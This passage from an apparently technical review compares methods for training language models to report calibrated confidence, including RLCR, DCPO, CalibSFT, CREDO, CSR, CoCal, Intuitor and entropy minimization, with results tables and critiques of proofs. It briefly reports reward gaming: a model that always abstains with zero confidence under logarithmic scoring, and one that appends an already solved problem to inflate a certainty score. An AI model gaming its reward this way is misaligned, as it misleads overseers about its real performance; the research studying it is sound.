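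A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence avoids any penalty but earns exactly 0, slightly less than the 0.04 that an honest guess with a 20% chance of being right earns on average. Whether honest guessing always earns more depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives a penalty of $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Under this rule, the same honest guess earns about −0.30 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer earns more until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

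Damani and colleagues showed this in a small test. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also let it answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. When trained with the logarithmic score, it almost always answered −1, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on ordinary questions, where accuracy was only a few points lower than with the Brier score.

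### Results with RLCR

The main experiment started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of the two relevant paragraphs, so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. They also removed the training algorithm's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence.

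In one example, two models had to name the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas without either of the relevant paragraphs. The model trained with RLCR noted that he had appeared in French and Italian films, answered "French", and gave 40% confidence because nothing stated his nationality. The model trained only for correctness asserted that he was American.

The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering facts, common sense, science and mathematics. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the correctness-only model's answers are right.

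| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

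RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. Its average ECE on the other datasets combines very different results, such as 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.30, worse than the 0.09 of the correctness-only model, which stated 85–100% confidence on everything and happened to be right 91% of the time. RLCR's accuracy there was also 91%, so most of its error must have been underconfidence. Its AUROC was still much better, 0.73 compared with 0.50.

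The reward matters much more than the prompt to RLCR's improvement, although the analysis that the prompt asks for could explain some of it. The correctness-only model did not write an analysis, and asking it for one only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. Skipping the analysis also cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the correctness-only model's 92.

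RLCR had less of an advantage over the classifier on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both had an ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics sets, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only model's stated confidence. Accuracy was about 73% for all of them. But the classifier had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR caught up after a short fine-tuning stage on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1.

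Results also depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training, and an AUROC of only 0.58.

Trained confidence can also help choose among several answers to the same question. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave the RLCR model higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven question sets. Althoubi found no such benefit from weighting in models without this training.

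### The argument that accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward sets them against each other. Take a question on which the model is overconfident, and assume that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then also raises average confidence, which is already too high. In their proof, the directions of improvement for accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product:

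$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar{c}}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, c) < 0,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is average confidence on the question, $\ell$ is the calibration loss, and the covariance is taken over the model's responses.

But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss, even though training is raising it. Suppose that a model's confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, average confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.30. For the squared gap, including the missing term gives

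$$-2(\bar{c} - \bar{z})\,\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(z,c) - \mathrm{Var}(z)\bigr],$$

where $\bar{z}$ is accuracy on the question. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance of the outcome, and the product is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict exists only for an update that treats accuracy as constant and lowers average confidence by making confident responses rarer, since those are more often right.

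There is a simpler reason to expect RLCR to cost accuracy on hard problems. At a stated confidence $c$, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

$$\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - \bigl[-c^2\bigr] = 2c.$$

With correctness-only training, a correct answer always earns 1 more than an incorrect one. With the added confidence term, if a model has learned to state 10% on a very hard problem, a rare success earns only 0.2 more than a failure, so training reinforces the success less. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would restore the scale, but differences in stated confidence between responses would then add more noise to the training signal for reasoning.

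Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Compared with a correctness-only model that also had to state its confidence, RLCR was less accurate on the two AIME competitions (32.8% versus 40.0% on AIME 2024) but more accurate on the three easier mathematics sets. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, less than a point below that model's and about 4 points below that of a correctness-only model that did not have to state its confidence.

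### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive

$$-\,|c - t|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar{z}_{\text{group}} + (1-\lambda)\,z,$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{group}}$ is the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Each reward updates only its own tokens. If two of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones. CALIBER also uses the group's success rate, but only as a target for the confidence stated before solving.

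The group's accuracy again makes the target less noisy, but here it also limits how much a model's confidence can differ between correct and incorrect answers. In this example, a model that could recognise every correct answer would still learn to state a confidence of 0.625 instead of 1.

The absolute gap is also not a proper scoring rule. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should state 0.25 here, but stating 0.125, the more common target, gives the smallest average gap. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method leads to accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

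In experiments with Qwen3-8B, DCPO combined the accuracy of correctness-only training with good calibration. Across five mathematics sets, its average accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Its advantage was larger in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.914 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. On all three programming test sets, DCPO was more accurate than RLCR, but its ECE was only slightly lower.

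Using only the group's accuracy as the target raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, and using only the individual outcome lowered accuracy by 2 points. Removing the separation between the two rewards raised ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%.

Damani and colleagues had earlier separated the two goals differently, by taking a model already trained only for correctness and then training only its analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, both worse than RLCR's. They suggest that a correctness-only model may be a poor starting point for learning about confidence, or that the two goals help each other during training. DCPO trains for both goals from the beginning, so this result does not settle whether separation helps.

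Two later papers repeated the comparison with the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, and the same training dataset, DeepScaleR. Ma and colleagues tested on five mathematics benchmarks, Fan and colleagues on seven, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* on eight.

| Test sets | Correctness-only, accuracy | Correctness-only, ECE | RLCR, accuracy | RLCR, ECE | DCPO, accuracy | DCPO, ECE |
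|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 57.4% | 0.372 | 56.5% | 0.139 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Seven | 70.6% | 0.199 | 68.2% | 0.159 | 72.2% | 0.217 |
| Eight | 64.2% | 0.315 | 65.3% | 0.145 | 64.7% | 0.122 |

RLCR had a lower ECE than correctness-only training in every comparison. DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in two of the three comparisons, but it had a higher ECE than both other methods in Fan and colleagues' runs. The papers used different test problems and training settings. For example, Fan and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, while Ma and colleagues allowed up to 3,000. The order of two methods can change this much even with the same model and training data, so readers cannot rank them using scores from separate papers.

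### How habitual numbers obstruct learning

Both rewards depend on the model trying different confidence values, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* shows how a reasoning model's tendency to state a few high numbers slows training. As with whole responses, training pushes the model towards a value in proportion to how often the model already produces it.

Suppose that the true chance of success is 20% and the model states 0.9 in 98% of its responses and 0.2 in the other 2%. With the Brier penalty, the average scores of the two values are −0.65 and −0.16. The gradient towards 0.2 is

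$$0.02 \times \bigl[-0.16 - (-0.64)\bigr] \approx 0.01.$$

If the model used the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.12. With eight attempts per question, the better value would also never appear on about 85% of questions.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The paper also reports that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, but its test results show an increase from 0.719 to 0.824. This weak adjustment to difficulty therefore seems to slow learning without preventing it.

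The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers select an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all the selected responses, but it learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

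| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, eight mathematics sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered ECE as far as RLCR did, with almost no change in accuracy. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved ECE and AUROC for all five methods tested. But on questions outside mathematics, most of them factual, fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, and raising it again required reinforcement learning. The extra step requires 50 responses per training question and another round of training.

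The benefit also depends on the scale used to express confidence. With two-decimal probabilities, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE by more than 5 points. When the model could state only low, medium or high confidence, the reduction was less than 2 points.

### Confidence from a reserved token pair

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, avoids the habit by not having the model write a number. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence ($H$) and one for low ($L$). After the answer and a short analysis, the model's confidence is the relative probability of the two:

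$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}.$$

Training a model to write its confidence as a number has two disadvantages. First, the number can vary randomly between samples, which adds error even when the average is right. If the target is 0.5 and the model writes 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time, its squared error is 0.09 every time. Second, the reward scores only the sampled number and provides no direct gradient towards a better one. CREDO's confidence is a continuous function of the model's weights, so training can directly reduce the squared gap to the target. The target is the same mixture of group accuracy and individual outcome that DCPO uses.

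CREDO still bases the reward for the answer on correctness, but it gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the stated confidence. For example, a success at 10% confidence counts for more than one at 90%. RLCR does the opposite, because the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks as confidence falls.

Across three training runs on Qwen3-8B, CREDO averaged about 75% accuracy on the seven mathematics sets, with an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.933. The best results among the other methods were 72.2%, 0.159 and 0.848. In programming, CREDO had an accuracy of 60.0% and an ECE of 0.064, compared with 55.3% and 0.075 for RLCR.

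The finer scale helps in deciding which answers to accept. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 distinct confidence thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. Of the half of its answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.8% for DCPO. Models that write their confidence as a number also contain some of this information. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits, instead of sampling one number, raised the correctness-only model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, but hardly changed its ECE.

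The calibration gain held up better than the accuracy gain when Fan and colleagues changed the settings. Raising the weight on the calibration loss from 0.03, the value used in the main experiments, to 0.05 left ECE on mathematics at about 0.10 but lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 70.8%, slightly below DCPO's 71.5% with the same random seed. The 0.03 weight gave the highest accuracy on the test sets, so the reported advantage may be somewhat overstated.

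In mathematics, a separate confidence predictor attached to a model rewarded only for correctness was nearly as well calibrated as CREDO, with an ECE of 0.106 compared with CREDO's 0.094 in the same run. The gap was wider in programming, where the predictor's ECE was 0.125 and CREDO's was 0.052. CREDO also requires access to token probabilities, so a user who sees only the model's text could not read the model's confidence.

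### Rewarding agreement between right answers

Another option is to train the answers so that agreement between them becomes a better sign of correctness. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, developed a method called calibration with semantic reward (CSR). The model never states a confidence. For each question, it gives eight answers, and another model judges which ones are correct and which have the same meaning. If $a_j$ is the share of the other answers that agree with answer $j$, the reward is

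$$R_j = z_j + w\,\bigl[z_j a_j + (1-z_j)(1-a_j)\bigr].$$

An answer earns a bonus if it is right and agrees with the others, or if it is wrong and disagrees with them. The weight $w$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia eight times and answers Canberra three times, Sydney three times, and Melbourne and Perth once each. With $w = 1$, each Canberra answer earns 1.29, each Sydney answer earns 0.71, and the Melbourne and Perth answers earn 1 each. Correctness-only training would give all five wrong answers zero, so it would not discourage the model from repeating Sydney.

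The example also shows why the correctness term is necessary. Without it, Melbourne would earn 1 and Canberra only 0.29. When Yu and colleagues trained with the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3%. Even the full reward can favour a wrong answer late in training. If only one of the eight answers is right, that answer earns 1, while a wrong answer that no other response shares earns 1.2.

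They trained three chat models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short-answer questions. Confidence came from 16 answers per question, grouped by meaning. It is 1 if they all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. These are averages over the four sets:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, CSR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, CSR | AUROC, correctness-only | AUROC, CSR |
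|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 43.0% | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.8% | 32.9% | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Both models in each row estimate confidence the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. CSR also had a lower average ECE than RLCR on all three models (0.108 to 0.130, compared with 0.163 to 0.199). But in that comparison, CSR used 16 answers per question, while RLCR used a single answer with a stated confidence.

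CSR lowered average accuracy by at most 2 points, although on HotpotQA itself Llama's accuracy was 27.0% with CSR and 30.8% with correctness-only training. Estimating confidence also requires comparing 120 pairs of answers per question. Replacing the judge with a simple measure of word overlap, in both training and testing, changed average ECE by at most 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06, mostly on questions with longer answers.

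CSR addresses the concentrated errors that Althoubi found in thinking models. Yu and colleagues did not test it on long reasoning traces, where training with eight attempts per question would take much more compute than it does for short answers.

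## Whether calibration trained on mathematics carries over to facts

Most methods that reward calibrated confidence train on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If this training improves a model's estimates of its own uncertainty in general, its calibration should also improve on factual questions. If the model only learns how often it solves certain kinds of problem, the improvement should fade on other kinds of question.

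In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics alone and then tested it on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. They conclude that calibration is a "meta-skill" that transfers even to subjects the model knows little about.

### From a risk threshold to a confidence reward

The method starts from a threshold $t$, which sets how sure the model must be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

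$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4 points, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose half a point on average by answering.

Wu and colleagues first put a random threshold in the prompt for each training question. This failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess costs nothing. They then had the model state a confidence $c$ with every answer and applied the threshold afterwards, counting the response as an abstention if $c$ was below $t$. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

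$$R = 2cz - c^2 = z - (c-z)^2,$$

which is the RLCR reward. The threshold gives a new reason for using it: a model that maximises this reward suits users with any tolerance for error.

They compared stated confidence with a second estimate from the critic. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains this network alongside the model to predict the model's reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a response can serve as the probability that the answer is right.

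Both estimates worked well on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.715 before training to 0.902 after. The critic's estimate reached 0.881, compared with 0.706 for GPT-5's stated confidence.

### Low accuracy on SimpleQA

These are the results on SimpleQA, with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that does not use bins:

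| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Trained to state its confidence | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic's estimate | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

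The small model's calibration error matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Grok 4's is clearly lower and GPT-5's is lower still. The abstract nevertheless describes the small model as on par with frontier models, including Grok 4 and Gemini. Even with similar calibration error, Gemini and the small model behaved very differently. Gemini's implied confidence was close to 100% and it was right about half the time, while the small model's implied confidence was about 52% and it was almost always wrong.

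The small model was therefore still badly overconfident. If it had answered only when its confidence was at least 50%, it would have chosen wrongly between answering and abstaining on 46% of questions. It could have withheld a right answer on at most 5.8% of questions, so it would have given a wrong answer on at least 40%.

Low accuracy also makes the fall in calibration error hard to interpret, because a model that gave 6% confidence to every answer would have an error near zero even though its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues note that very weak models can judge their limits more easily, and they treat AUROC as the fairer comparison.

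The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is thus the best evidence in the study that something carried over. The critic's estimates were far too high on SimpleQA, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they generalised less well than stated confidence. But the critic's AUROC was slightly higher than that of stated confidence, so its ranking of answers transferred even though the scale of its estimates did not.

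The SimpleQA comparison does not include stated confidence from a model trained on the same mathematics for correctness alone. Some of the gain may come from the correctness training, which by itself raised AUROC on BeyondAIME from 0.715 to 0.786. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* includes this control. On its eight sets of mostly factual questions, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.642 for correctness-only training. On mathematics, the gain was nearly twice as large, from 0.732 to 0.824. Four of the five calibration rewards in the study improved AUROC outside mathematics, so the transfer is not limited to one method. With CALIBER, the AUROC of Finlay and colleagues' smaller model on SimpleQA also rose only modestly, from 0.592 to 0.669.

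RLCR's average confidence also followed difficulty less closely outside mathematics. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 across the eight mathematics sets and 0.51 across the eight other sets. Eight sets are few for a correlation, but the drop is consistent with the smaller gain in AUROC.

### A separate network that learns confidence

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, keep confidence out of the model's own training. Their method, companion confidence calibration (CoCal), trains a small second network on the responses that the model produces during correctness-only reinforcement learning. The steps are:

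1. The model writes eight responses to each mathematics problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers save the activations of the model's last layer for each response, taking both the values at the final token and the average over all tokens.
3. The small network learns to predict a target from these activations. In one version, the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the other, a right answer has the share of the eight responses that were right as its target, and a wrong answer has 0.
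4. The main model updates on the correctness reward alone, so learning confidence cannot reduce its accuracy.

The small network is trained on the responses in the order the model produced them, including many early mistakes. Ni and colleagues stored the data and trained the network afterwards. CoCal requires access to the model's activations and does not change the confidence the model states in words.

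They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, then tested it on five mathematics sets and the five sets of factual questions in HonestyBench's out-of-domain split. The table gives averages over each group of five and uses the version of CoCal with the group target. The "later network" has the same design and targets but was trained on new responses that the finished model generated for the same problems.

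| Confidence estimate | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness-only training | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Stated, DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Later network | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| Average token probability | 0.172 | 0.843 | 0.559 | 0.717 |
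| Agreement over ten runs | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |

CoCal's ECE was almost the same on facts as on mathematics, while RLCR's more than tripled. But CoCal's ECE of 0.104 on facts is only slightly better than a constant confidence would achieve. The model answered 31% of the factual questions correctly on average, with a range from 11% to 57% across the five sets, so a predictor that gave every answer 31% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.12.

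The AUROC of 0.725 rules out anything that simple. A comparison with the later network on SQuAD, one of the factual sets, also suggests that CoCal did more than lower its confidence by the right amount. Both networks judged the same answers, 31.7% of which were correct, and their average confidence was almost identical (0.352 for CoCal and 0.344 for the later network). But CoCal's ECE was 0.037, while the later network's was 0.143. Ni and colleagues think that CoCal benefited from a broader range of successes and failures, since a finished model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. The later network's training data was also shuffled, so the source of the responses was not the only difference.

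Two signals that need no confidence training ranked the factual answers about as well as CoCal did, but their ECEs were far worse. Average token probability, which takes a single run, had an AUROC of 0.717, and agreement over ten runs had 0.739. CoCal's training on mathematics mostly helped it match its confidence to its accuracy on facts, and it was hardly better than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

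### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) offers a possible reason for this limit. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. A small trained readout from each model's activations produced the confidence estimates. On held-out question categories, training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

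They then asked what the trained confidence was following. One candidate was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. Another was how concentrated the model's answers are. With $M$ options and an entropy of $H$ over them, concentration is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, right or wrong.

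Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. Given four cities, it puts 97% on Istanbul and 1% on each of the others, including Ankara, the right answer. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its concentration is 0.88, the same as on a question where it puts 97% on the right option. If its confidence follows concentration, it will be equally high on both questions.

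Qwen3.5-9B showed this failure on medical questions. On held-out topics such as ophthalmology, its trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

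On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. But the held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed concentration more closely than it followed accuracy. For these models, the correlation with concentration was 0.14 higher than the correlation with accuracy on those subjects, but 0.23 lower on arithmetic.

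The better result on arithmetic seems to depend on having trained on similar questions. The less a test question's text resembled the training data, the closer confidence came to concentration. The order of learning on science and medicine also fits this explanation. Confidence followed concentration early in training. Later it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on held-out topics. The researchers compare this later stage to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results.

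Concentration is a useful guide to accuracy when a model knows a subject well, because most of its firm beliefs are true. This could explain how training on mathematics improves AUROC on facts without giving the model any way to spot a false belief. It would also explain why CoCal ranked factual answers about as well as token probabilities and agreement, which measure something close to concentration. That link is inferred from separate experiments. A more direct test would divide a mathematics-trained model's factual errors into those that repeat across runs and those that vary, and compare its confidence in each group.

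The study of the ten models tests the general claim only indirectly. Most of its training sets were factual multiple-choice questions, and even the arithmetic ones needed only a single calculation, which the models did without writing any reasoning. It also measured confidence before the models answered, whereas Wu's and Ni's groups measured it afterwards, when a written solution was available as evidence. This difference may affect transfer. When Ni and colleagues trained a version of CoCal that was given only the question, its AUROC on facts was 0.650, compared with 0.725 for the version that was given the response, although the two also had different training targets. Confidence given after a long trace might therefore carry over better than the study suggests, except where every trace leads to the same false answer.

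## Reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own certainty

Nearly all the training rewards discussed so far depend on an answer key. Some researchers instead reward the model's own certainty, which requires no answer key. The model attempts each question several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts it was most certain of, whether or not they are right. Users might rely on the same signals of certainty to decide which answers to trust, so optimising these signals could make them less useful as evidence that an answer is correct.

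### Token-level and whole-output certainty

Suppose a model writes an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be its probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at position $t$. Self-certainty is the average distance of these distributions from the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr).$$

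An entropy reward can work at the level of tokens or of the whole output. The token-level version adds up the entropy at each position and reverses the sign, and the whole-output version is the log-probability of the text the model wrote:

$$r_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad r_{\text{output}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t).$$

Both entropy rewards have a maximum of zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, suppose the top token's probability rises from 0.97 to 0.997 and each of the others falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Entropy falls from 0.17 to 0.02, close to its minimum of zero, while self-certainty rises from 2.1 to 3.8.

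The whole-output reward depends on which tokens the model chose. If the answer is a single token, the most likely answer gets the highest reward. The token-level reward and self-certainty would give every single-token answer the same score, because they depend only on the distribution the model chose from. In longer outputs, they favour early choices that make the later text more predictable.

### Intuitor

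*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which keeps the GRPO algorithm but replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty. Zhao, Kang and colleagues started with pretrained Qwen2.5 models, trained them on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, and compared the results with ordinary GRPO, which used the correct answers. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

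| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 55.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 82.9% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Intuitor | 87.3% | 75.0% | 19.0% | 57.4% |

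On mathematics, Intuitor came close to GRPO with the 3-billion-parameter model and matched or beat it with the 7-billion-parameter model. On LiveCodeBench, its large advantage with the smaller model disappeared with the larger one. Random rewards severely degraded the smaller model, so self-certainty must have provided useful information.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to respond in the expected form. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

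Intuitor uses self-certainty only to compare attempts at the same question. When the researchers instead maximised self-certainty directly through the loss function, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the outputs, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this in the same test. The original settings also failed on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more attempts per question.

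### Entropy minimization

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two entropy rewards and a fine-tuning method that directly lowers token-level entropy. It used about 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts without their answers. In the table below, RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The Llama averages are calculated from the paper's results for each of the five mathematics sets.

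| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Eurus-2-7B, programming | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| RLOO, with answers | 43.9% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| GRPO, with answers | 42.1% | 25.4% | – |
| Entropy fine-tuning | 40.2% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Token-level reward | 42.9% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Whole-output reward | 41.6% | 26.4% | 20.5% |

On the Qwen model, entropy rewards did about as well as training with answers. On Llama, they added at most 1 point, compared with 6 for RLOO. Entropy rewards also made almost no difference when a Qwen chat model had to predict a person's values from statements about that person. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that is already good at the task and whose confidence tracks correctness.

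The training was not entirely independent of labels either, since the researchers used a validation set, which presumably had answers, to choose when to stop each reinforcement learning run. The stopping point matters because accuracy under such rewards can rise and then fall.

Another concern is that the Qwen models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* avoided this by pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on strictly decontaminated data. Minimizing entropy on one unlabelled example for about ten training steps still improved the model's reasoning substantially. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from a single problem without an answer, so the training must mostly have changed how it used what it already knew.

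### Why these rewards sharpen existing beliefs

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards work by sharpening the model's initial distribution. Their analysis starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the reward $r$ is fixed, the best distribution over outputs is

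$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the output under the starting model. The exponential then becomes a power of the starting probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

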